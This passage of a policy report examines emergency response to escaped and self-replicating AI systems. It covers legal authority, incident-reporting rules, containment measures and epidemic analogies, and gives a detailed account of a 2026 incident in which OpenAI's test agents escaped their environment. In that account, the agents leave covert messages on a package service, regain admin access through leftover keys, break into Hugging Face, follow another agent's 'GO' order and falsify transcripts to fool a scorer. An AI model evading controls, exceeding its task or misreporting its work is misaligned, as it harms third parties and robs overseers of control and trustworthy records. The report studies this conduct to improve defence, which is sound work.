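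Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. The second turn introduced an equally capable open-weight model, against which their influence over the first developer was no use.

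### Who can give the order

No single authority can order every step of a response today.

| Step | Who can order it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Close accounts or withdraw a hosted model | The developer | Doesn't affect weights that others hold |
| Suspend rented machines | The cloud provider, under its contract | Covers only its own customers |
| Disconnect or clean a host | Its owner, or in some cases police with a court order | There may be thousands of owners |
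| Withdraw a model from the EU market | The European Commission can request it | Copies already on people's computers keep running |
| Restrict public networks | British ministers through the regulator Ofcom, or the US president in wartime | An AI incident may not meet the legal conditions |
| Impose emergency rules across the economy | The British government, with Parliament's approval | The rules expire after 30 days |

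Companies can act fastest, but they don't always have a reason to. A cloud provider that suspends thousands of customers bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. Gomez and colleagues see a similar problem with reporting, since developers notice most of the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to disclose them. They consider this an argument for mandatory reporting.

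Existing reporting laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to actual harm, such as death or injury. Gomez and colleagues find one trigger that doesn't require harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model that copied itself onto a stranger's server without deceiving its developer might therefore not be reportable until someone was hurt. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

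The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it has caused. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is better suited to replicating systems. It gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out. Five days is still slow, because a population that doubles every 1.6 days would grow almost ninefold in that time.

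Financial regulation offers a better model for incidents that start small. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and other financial firms must combine incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds are also fairly low, such as 100,000 affected clients or a cost of €100,000. By contrast, SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If twenty companies each found one copy, they could all regard it as minor, and the outbreak would become apparent only if a rule required their reports to be combined.

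Gomez and colleagues built a framework that uses both immediate triggers and combined reports, and tried it on ten AI incidents. They escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One alert concerned a coding agent that had publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. The test is encouraging, but it is limited because the team judged its own framework and none of the incidents involved self-replication.

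Emergency powers are even less settled, especially in the United States. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut their models down, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) explains. The bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026).

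Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it is still dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. California and Congress produced more proposals in November, but none had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Even a clear order to a developer wouldn't stop an open-weight model running on hijacked computers.

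Older American laws could fill part of the gap. The Communications Act lets the president close wired communications networks during a war or the threat of one, though lawyers disagree about how far this applies to the internet. The attribution problem from RAND's exercise matters here too, because an attack by China might meet that condition while one by an AI system acting for no government might not. Courts can also authorise officials to clean private computers. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners first.

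Britain has broader powers that don't mention AI. Ministers can have Ofcom order a telecoms company to suspend its service if this is necessary for public safety or national security. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can also issue emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications, energy or food supplies. The EU has no comparable emergency power over AI, and national security remains the responsibility of its member states. China ranks AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

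Officials may have the formal power to act without being ready to use it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists response capacity that "exists on paper only" among the main problems, along with late detection and a lack of enforcement. An official who has never practised a shutdown may well hesitate to order one on a 5% chance.

Under the British emergency law, ministers can make regulations before Parliament votes, but these lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless it approves them. A similar rule for AI might make containment orders easier to give. A fairly junior official could block traffic or isolate a data centre at once, provided that someone more senior confirmed the order within hours. Once confirmed, the order should have no fixed end date, because copies of the AI system could stay dormant until that date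 had passed. It should instead stay in force until defenders have checked for such copies.

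## How the response to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident unfolded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Many agents acted together, but OpenAI had started them itself and they did not copy their own weights, so the incident can't show how fast copies spread. It is more useful as a test of escalation, because people had to decide several times whether to stop agents that kept getting around their controls.

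The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave notes for each other. Most of the notes were about tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents were largely looking for ways to cheat.

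METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored.

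### The warnings before the break-in

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

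Staff may have found such behaviour less alarming because the test was about breaking into software. But pausing an internal test does little more than delay a company's work. Under the cost formula for escalation, even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause while somebody investigated.

The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before that alert, and they kept using it until their traffic brought the service down on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline that day, saved its storage for analysis and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt version online with the known weakness blocked, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board.

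Staff had seen the message board in both May and June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of responding to the July break-in did not know about it or what it meant that agents were communicating. An internal rule for combining related incidents, like the EU's rule for banks, might have brought these reports together.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI published two accounts of its own on 26 August. The technical report says the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". "Should have" seems right at least for 27 June, when responders already knew which run was responsible.

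### A clean-up that lasted two days

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They had a new message board by that afternoon. Responders had blocked the route they knew about, but the agents found another that was unknown to both OpenAI and the software's maker.

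The clean-up also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. Some of that training had rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to later agents. Erasing the board removed the old notes, but agents still tended to write new ones, and every new run added more of these agents.

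Agents returned again on 19 July, running on a different internal model. They found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders who search only for running agents or stored weights would miss such material, so an escalation policy should also require them to look for leftover tools and replace any credentials that agents could have seen.

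Useful knowledge also outlasted individual agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that was running low on its computing budget and sent its research notes to a newly started agent with a much larger budget. The new agent became one of the board's main organisers, so stopping the first agent after that would have achieved little.

### How Hugging Face responded

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, starting on a Saturday. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An AI model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July.

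Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials, all before the company knew which model was responsible. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role, it confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two teams made contact. As in RAND's exercise, some containment made sense before anyone had identified the attacker.

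The containment may look more effective than it was, though. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven they identified as the attack's main coordinators. They don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face therefore locked out a much smaller group the next day and might have had more trouble with the full one.

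Hugging Face also ran into an unexpected problem when it tried to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Anthropic used in its replication tests, and finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days. It advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Defenders could also arrange special access with a provider in advance, like the access OpenAI gave Hugging Face afterwards.

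When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet suspect its own agents and was only asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

### From the second alert to the shutdown

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the tool, but a longer delay would have given them more time to try.

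On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside storage account that OpenAI's investigators had. The companies compared this evidence and linked the two cases.

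| Step | Time after the 19 July alert |
|---|---|
| Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5.5 hours |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face link their cases | 1 day |
| OpenAI tells the public | 2 days |
| Staff report that the model family is shut down | 4 days |
| OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| Staff find and shut down one more checkpoint | 10 days |

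On 29 July, staff found a checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training) from the same model family. It received little traffic, which may be why they had missed it. OpenAI's report of a complete shutdown on 23 July was premature, even though the company controlled the machines and knew which models it was looking for.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI described the case on 20 July.

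### What METR and Redwood found

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they joined very quickly once the attack looked promising. Among agents that had already been on the board for several hours, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July. The attack grew because agents recruited others that were already running. A defender who saw only the growing number of attackers could easily have mistaken this for replication.

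Some agents also falsified their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made a command appear to return something it had not. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, intended to fool the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. But Wijk and colleagues can't rule out better falsifications, which would be harder to find. Defenders therefore can't fully trust transcripts, even those from the developer's own systems.

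A search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, found only between three and six agents that considered contacting a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. Some appealed to the message board instead, including one that saw a private key in some logs and asked the other agents for urgent containment. A simple way to contact staff might help, but an escalation policy can't rely on agents to report problems.

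Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes a few more that withdrew. It also describes an agent that paused over running unauthorised code, then continued when another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

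These findings cover only part of the incident. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the May warning, the events of 19 July and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators could not question the main model. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt they would have caught any.

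The findings also depended on how much data the investigators had. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had successfully falsified records until their third visit, after OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts that partly overlapped with the earlier set. OpenAI had invited them back voluntarily. Agreeing on outside investigators' access before an incident would make such findings depend less on a developer's goodwill.

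### New triggers and decision rights

In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is developing severity levels with a set response for each. Triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. These triggers don't require any damage, unlike the dollar thresholds in some other plans. The protocol will also name the teams that must respond and specify who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

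The most concrete change is a time limit on responding to alerts. Automated monitors now read models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behavior. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on automatic shutdown if nobody responds.

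If these limits had applied to the 19 July alert, the runs would have stopped by about 13:00, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The rule might also have changed the 27 June decision, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real, but only if staff had put the alert in the most severe category. Even an hour would be a long delay when containing a system that replicates quickly.

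OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself after closely studying this kind of behaviour. Anthropic also found that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor.

The plan is less precise about restarting. OpenAI promises to decide who may approve a restart, but it has not published a test comparable to the 30-minute rule for what those people must verify first. On 7 July, staff restarted the evaluations after blocking the known weakness, but blocking it was not enough.

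The late response also delayed OpenAI's own work. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Stopping one test run in June would have been much less disruptive, although it might not have prevented the later attack if staff had restarted the run without understanding what the agents were doing.

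Critics were asking for more openness well before the plan appeared. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was continuing. OpenAI's August report answered many of those questions, but Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that same week and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. The state inquiries could cover decisions that METR and Redwood had no mandate to assess, including the decision to let the run continue on 27 June.

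## Containing the spread

Containment means cutting the routes by which copies reach new hosts. Which routes to cut depends on what the system needs, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Today's replicating systems are only software, so they need just the first three. Defenders can cut many smaller routes before considering shutting down a data centre or a country's network.

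The measures below run roughly from narrow to broad. Broader measures tend to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

| Measure | What it cuts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | All traffic to and from one machine | Copies nobody has found |
| Revoke credentials | Logins with stolen passwords and keys | Software flaws, and sessions already open |
| Patch a flaw | One way into every machine that has the flaw | Every other way in |
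| Suspend a cloud account | Everything the account rents | Accounts with other providers |
| Divide a network | Movement between its parts | Movement within each part |
| Filter between networks | Traffic that the filter recognises | Disguised traffic and unfiltered paths |

### Hosts and credentials

Staff can isolate a host by unplugging it or by configuring the network equipment to block its traffic. They shouldn't rely on software on the host itself, because a copy with full control of the machine could switch it off.

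Households have no security staff, so somebody else would have to isolate their infected devices. Schneier (2010), in *Internet Quarantines*, discusses a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft that internet providers cut off infected computers, clean and update them, and then let them reconnect. Some private networks already moved machines that failed a security check to a restricted part of the network. Quarantine by internet providers might work against copies on TV boxes, but a provider usually sees one connection per household, so a family could lose its internet access because of one infected TV box.

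Staff should isolate the machines a copy controls before they revoke credentials. If they change a password first, the copy can read the new one when someone uses it on one of those machines. Changing a password may also leave existing sessions open, and it doesn't disable leftover keys like those that let agents back in at OpenAI.

If defenders can't isolate every infected host at once, they should start with any GPU hosts that other copies depend on. Copies can switch from one GPU host to another, so defenders would have to cut off all of these hosts at about the same time and block the remaining copies from reaching models elsewhere. A copy on a TV box that can't reach a model is effectively dormant, so defenders can clean it later.

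Machines that store passwords for many other machines, or supply software to them, should probably come next. OpenAI's package service was one of these, and it mattered more than any single machine running an agent.

### One phone call to a cloud provider

A cloud provider can stop all of a customer's rented machines within minutes, wherever they are, and keep the disks for investigators. It can also cancel the account's access keys and refuse new accounts that use the same payment card. The copies on the disks are dormant but could run again if the account were restored, so the provider shouldn't restore it just because the customer complains.

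The provider is less certain to agree to do this. Providers are used to suspending customers who don't pay or who attack other people's computers. An agent that pays on time and breaks no obvious rule looks like a good customer, particularly if a company or a human helper holds the account. The caller might also be lying, since a false report would be an easy way to knock a competitor offline.

Developers and providers could settle most of this in advance by naming contacts and agreeing on what evidence is enough. They could also agree on a short suspension, perhaps an hour, while the provider checks the report. A suspension would inconvenience most innocent customers but could be dangerous for a hospital, so the provider would need to know which accounts to treat differently.

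A suspension by one provider may not gain much time. If it stops three quarters of the copies, the population recovers after two doublings, which take 3.2 days at the Toronto worm's estimated speed and 80 minutes if copies double every 40 minutes. In general, stopping a share f of the copies gains

log₂(1/(1 − f)) doubling times

Even stopping 99% of the copies sets their growth back by fewer than seven doublings. Defenders who find copies at several providers should therefore call all the providers at about the same time, or copies still running at the last one may replace those already stopped.

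### Why one patch isn't enough

Computer owners patched too slowly to stop the Code Red worm, even though a patch already existed. Moore, Shannon and colleagues note in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that a security update for a new flaw usually takes days to design and test. They expected containment to be faster because defenders can recognise and block a worm before they fully understand it.

A worm that looks for its own way in is also harder to stop by patching. In the Toronto experiment, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, according to Guan and colleagues, so fixing one would have left about thirty. Some weaknesses, such as a password reused on several machines, have no patch.

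A patch can help when combined with other measures. Suppose the reproduction number is 2 and one flaw accounts for 30% of successful copying. Patching that flaw everywhere lowers the number to 1.4 at best, because some of the blocked copying may succeed through other flaws. The population still grows. If dividing the network also halves the remaining copying, the number falls from 1.4 to 0.7 and the population shrinks.

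Defenders can also make any step of an attack less likely to work. Clark multiplies the Toronto worm's success rates for finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and installing a copy, and gets about 37% for a complete attack. Halving any one of these rates would lower that to about 19%, although copies could partly make up for it by trying again.

Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. They also recommend wider use of network isolation and "zero-trust" designs, in which a machine must prove it is allowed to make a connection, even from inside the network. If the 33 machines in their experiment had been in three sealed groups of eleven, a worm that started in one group could have infected at most eleven. Most companies couldn't seal their groups completely, because staff need to move files and log in across them, but they could prepare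 the divisions in advance and close them when an alarm sounds.

### Filtering between networks

Moore and colleagues simulated a worm spreading across the internet to test how well any filtering system could contain it. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red infected, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. Since the internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected machine initially reached a new vulnerable one about every 20 minutes.

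The study compared two methods of containing a worm. With address blacklisting, every network refuses traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to identify each newly infected machine. With content filtering, every network refuses traffic that matches the worm's signature, a pattern of data in its attack, so identifying the signature once is enough to block every copy. A method counted as completely effective if, in 95% of outbreaks, the worm infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

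| | Address blacklisting | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time that keeps a Code Red-like worm to 1% | Under 20 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| Reaction time that keeps a worm ten times as fast to 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

The 20-minute limit for blacklisting is the time an infected machine takes to find another machine to infect. If defenders take longer, each infected machine infects more than one other on average before they block it. Content filtering allows more time because filters can stop the worm everywhere at once, even after it has spread freely for a while.

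These results assume that every network takes part. Content filtering did much worse when Moore and colleagues used a map of the internet from July 2001 and a two-hour reaction time. With three quarters of customer networks filtering, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 20 largest internet providers limited it to a minority of those machines, and filtering by the 40 largest kept it below 5%. Large providers also carry other networks' traffic, so just ten of them were on about 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

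Small gaps in filtering mattered a lot against a faster worm. With the 100 largest providers filtering, only 0.3% of the paths between networks stayed open, but a worm that tried 100 addresses a second could still reach 18% of the vulnerable machines, even if the filters reacted in less than a second.

The Toronto worm spread slowly enough for people to use the weaker method. By the earlier estimate, a copy took about 2.3 days on average to make another, so defenders who reliably found and blocked each copy within two days could contain the worm. Finding the copies would be much harder than blocking them. In the simulation, defenders identify every infected machine after a fixed delay, but a copy that attacks a few chosen machines is far less noticeable than one that tries ten addresses a second.

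Against an AI worm, content filtering may lose most of its advantage over blacklisting. Moore and colleagues warn that filtering works no better if every copy of a worm looks different, and an AI agent can write a new attack for each target. The model's weights file doesn't change in the same way, but encryption can hide it in transit. An agent might also search for an unfiltered path, whereas the worm in Moore and colleagues' simulation found one only by chance.

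Moore and colleagues also describe throttling, in which each computer limits how often it contacts machines it hasn't contacted before. If everyone used it, throttling could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten with little disruption to ordinary users. It would do little against a worm like the Toronto one, which spent most of its time analyzing each target.

### Containing influenza at its source

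In 2005, health planners feared that a bird flu virus in Southeast Asia would start to spread easily between people. Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (2005), in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia*, simulated 85 million people in and around Thailand to see whether a concentrated response could stop such an outbreak where it began. The main tool was an antiviral drug that health workers would give to healthy people near each case to prevent infection.

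| Measures | Highest reproduction number they could contain |
|---|---|
| Drugs for each patient's household, school and workplace | 1.25 |
| Drugs for everyone within 5 km of each case | 1.5 |
| Drugs by area, plus closing schools and workplaces | 1.7 |
| Drugs by area, plus a quarantine zone | 1.8 |
| All three area measures together | 1.9 |

The quarantine zone stopped only 80% of movements into and out of the affected area, but it still helped a great deal. Containing a virus with a reproduction number of R requires preventing a share 1 − 1/R of infections. If R is 1.8, that share is 44%, which no single measure achieved.

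Success also required health workers to detect the first cluster quickly, get drugs to people within about 48 hours of each new case, and reach more than 90% of those they were trying to protect. They needed at least three million courses of the drug and the cooperation of the public and of neighbouring countries. In a typical run, cases stayed near the source for the first 30 days and spread across the country between days 60 and 90, after which containment had little chance of working. Successful containment usually happened before health workers had detected 200 cases.

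*Combination strategies for pandemic influenza response* (2009) reviews this model and another from 2005, by Longini, which covered 500,000 people in a rural area. In Longini's model, preventive drugs alone could contain a virus with a reproduction number below 1.7. Adding household quarantine and a partly effective vaccine, given in advance, raised the limit to 2.4. The World Health Organization based its plans for containing influenza at the source on these two models.

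The plans had little chance of working in the next pandemic, because the new influenza virus was already spreading in Mexico and the United States when laboratories identified it in April 2009. *The first influenza pandemic in the new millennium* (2009) calls rapid containment "almost impossible to conceive" in a world with easy travel and crowded cities. Containment in the models depended on someone noticing the first cluster in time, and Ferguson and colleagues had already named surveillance as perhaps the greatest challenge.

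*Pandemic Influenza* (Mills, Robins and colleagues, 2006) raises another objection to containment, that a virus might start spreading between people several times in different places. If each containment attempt has a 90% chance of working, the chance that ten in a row work is only 35%. This is a serious problem for self-replicating AI systems built on open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can start another one.

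Ferguson and colleagues estimated that a person with influenza infects others after 2.6 days on average, close to the 2.3 days for the Toronto worm, so a 48-hour standard might also suit a slow AI system. The equivalent of the preventive drug would be to protect machines that show no sign of infection, for example by changing their passwords, closing services they don't need, or disconnecting them for a day. The machines "near" an infected one are those that share its passwords or often exchange data with it, even if they are on another continent.

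Ferguson and colleagues found that even a failed attempt at containment could delay a disease's wide spread by a month or more, which would give vaccine makers more time. Defenders against a self-replicating AI system could use a similar delay to write detection software and get more providers to cooperate.

### Vaccinating in rings

The eradication of smallpox is the best example of containment around individual cases. The global programme began in 1967 and aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. During Nigeria's civil war in 1967–68, vaccine ran short in the east of the country, and Bill Foege, a medical missionary working for the US Centers for Disease Control, vaccinated only patients' families and other close contacts. The outbreaks there disappeared (Breman, *Smallpox Eradication*, 2021).

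A disease can keep spreading among the people a mass vaccination campaign misses. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that more than 95% of people in Central Java had been vaccinated by 1969, yet the region recorded over 1,700 smallpox cases that year, nearly all among the few whom vaccinators had missed. Similarly, a self-replicating AI could keep spreading in a company that has patched 95% of its machines if the other 5% are old servers that all connect to each other.

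Under the new method, health workers isolated each patient at home, brought food, and hired a guard to stay around the clock until the scabs fell off. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, then everyone in neighbouring houses and in villages within 5 km, checking names against maps and a census. They telegraphed or phoned warnings to the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and those the patient had visited since. In India, as many as 150,000 people at a time went from village to village looking for cases, and found far more than the routine reports had shown. *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021) describes these steps. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

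Giving quarantined patients food may have mattered as much as posting a guard, since a hungry patient has a strong reason to go out. Owners of isolated computers will also be tempted to reconnect them if they can't work, so defenders should have spare machines ready.

Smallpox was unusually easy to contain by vaccinating the contacts of each case. The rash was easy to recognise, there were no carriers without symptoms, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually protected contacts. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, modelled the method and found that it can work if doctors diagnose infectious cases quickly, though an outbreak may still take a long time to subside. AI copies have no comparably visible sign, and a machine secured against one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Defenders could still trace the machines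 each copy has contacted, but they would have to secure each ring of contacts more thoroughly and check it more than once.

### The screwworm barrier in Panama

Sometimes defenders can't remove a population and have to keep it from spreading elsewhere for as long as it exists. The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat living flesh. The United States eliminated it by releasing enormous numbers of flies reared in a factory and sterilized with radiation. A female generally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

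The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026) describes how the United States and its partners pushed the screwworm fly south through Mexico and Central America and stopped at the Darién Gap in eastern Panama, without trying to eradicate it from South America. They kept releasing sterile flies over this narrow stretch of land so that any fertile flies coming north would fail to breed.

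The barrier protected North America for decades. In 2022, however, officials recorded 621 cases inside the barrier zone, the most since Panama eradicated the fly in 2006. They raised weekly production of sterile flies from 20 million to 24 million and hired more inspectors, and monthly cases fell by 30% between August and September. But the fly began spreading beyond the zone in January 2023, reaching southern Mexico by November 2024 and Texas on 3 June 2026.

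Nobody has officially explained the failure. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) points to a doubling of cattle numbers in the Darién region since 2006, farmers who didn't know how to treat wounds, and problems with supplies for the fly factory. Some researchers suspect that the sterile flies, after many generations in captivity, had become worse at competing for mates.

The United States had confirmed 45 cases of New World screwworm by 10 August and 128 by 12 November, according to Kite (2026), in *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*. The total had reached 218 by 4 December, according to Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026). Texas had 37 of these in the last week, up from 24 and 13 in the two weeks before, and now restricts animal movements in all or part of 50 counties. Central America and Mexico have had more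 than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*.

Regaining the lost ground takes far more flies than holding the barrier did. The factory in Panama now produces about 100 million a week, and Prensa Libre's *América necesita seis veces más moscas estériles para frenar el gusano barrenador* (2026) reports that production has to rise sixfold. New plants in Mexico and Texas should eventually add as many as 400 million a week. *US tests GMO flies in rush to fight flesh-eating livestock pest* (Polansek and Schlitz, 2026) reports that researchers in Panama are also preparing outdoor tests of a genetically modified fly that they hope will work better.

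AI copies don't mate, so sterile flies have no direct counterpart. A long-term barrier against copies might still be necessary if some survived where defenders couldn't reach them. It would belong where traffic must pass through a few points, such as a company's connections to the internet or the largest providers in Moore and colleagues' simulation. The number of machines behind it would keep growing, as the number of cattle did, and the defences would become outdated unless somebody kept testing them against current models.

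The 621 cases were a warning that the barrier was weakening, and the response, 20% more flies, turned out to be too small. An escalation policy could set in advance the number of copies inside a barrier zone that triggers a much larger response, and require that people and equipment be kept in reserve for it.

Long containment also creates pressure to relax it. The United States used to import more than a million cattle a year from Mexico, and feedlots and meat processors wanted the border reopened. The country has reopened four crossings in Arizona and New Mexico since August, according to the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service (USDA APHIS, 2026). All the most recent cases were in Texas, where no crossing has reopened, so the reopenings probably don't explain the rise in cases. But officials had to decide whether to resume trade while the outbreak was still growing, and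 a government that had restricted cloud computing for months would face the same pressure to lift its restrictions.

### Isolating early or watching longer

Isolating many machines soon after the first alarm can destroy evidence and warn the opponent. Switching a machine off erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's current instructions. It may also lock investigators out of an encrypted disk. It is usually better to cut the machine's connections but leave it running while staff copy its memory and disk, although some malicious programs destroy data when they lose their outside connection.

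If responders isolate only some copies, the others may detect that those copies have stopped responding and hide or change their methods. The people behind Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, released new versions to get around defenders' blocks, but an AI agent could adapt without a human updating it. Responders therefore have a reason to find as many copies as possible before isolating them together.

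Waiting to isolate known copies helps only if the search improves quickly enough. Suppose defenders have found 30 of 40 copies. If they isolate those now, ten remain. If they search for another day and the population doubles every 1.6 days, there will be about 62 copies, and they will have to find 52 of them, or 84%, to leave no more than ten. That may be realistic if they have just discovered a GPU host whose traffic reveals the others. If copies double every 40 minutes, there will be about 113 after just one more hour, and defenders will have to find 91% of them.

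These figures assume that defenders can only isolate copies they have found. A company that cuts its whole network off from the internet also traps the copies it hasn't found, provided none has already left. The machines can keep running, so most of the evidence survives. Copies inside the network may detect the disconnection, but they can't send a warning to any outside. The company can then divide the network and search each part in turn.

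It seems best for a single organisation to cut its outside network connections early and wait longer before switching off machines. The case for this is weaker for a group of networks with thousands of owners, who won't all disconnect at once and may give the copies hours of warning. Even one company will hesitate to disconnect if it can't take orders or pay staff offline, so it should run an exercise to find out how long it can manage without a connection.

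## Negotiating with a replicating system

Defenders can try to negotiate with an AI agent because, unlike a pest, a virus or an ordinary computer worm, it can read an offer, answer it and change its behaviour. Guidance on how to do this has to come from outside invasive species management and public health, mainly from hostage negotiation, ransom policy and bargaining theory, which studies how two sides divide what they could gain by agreeing.

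### What police gain by talking

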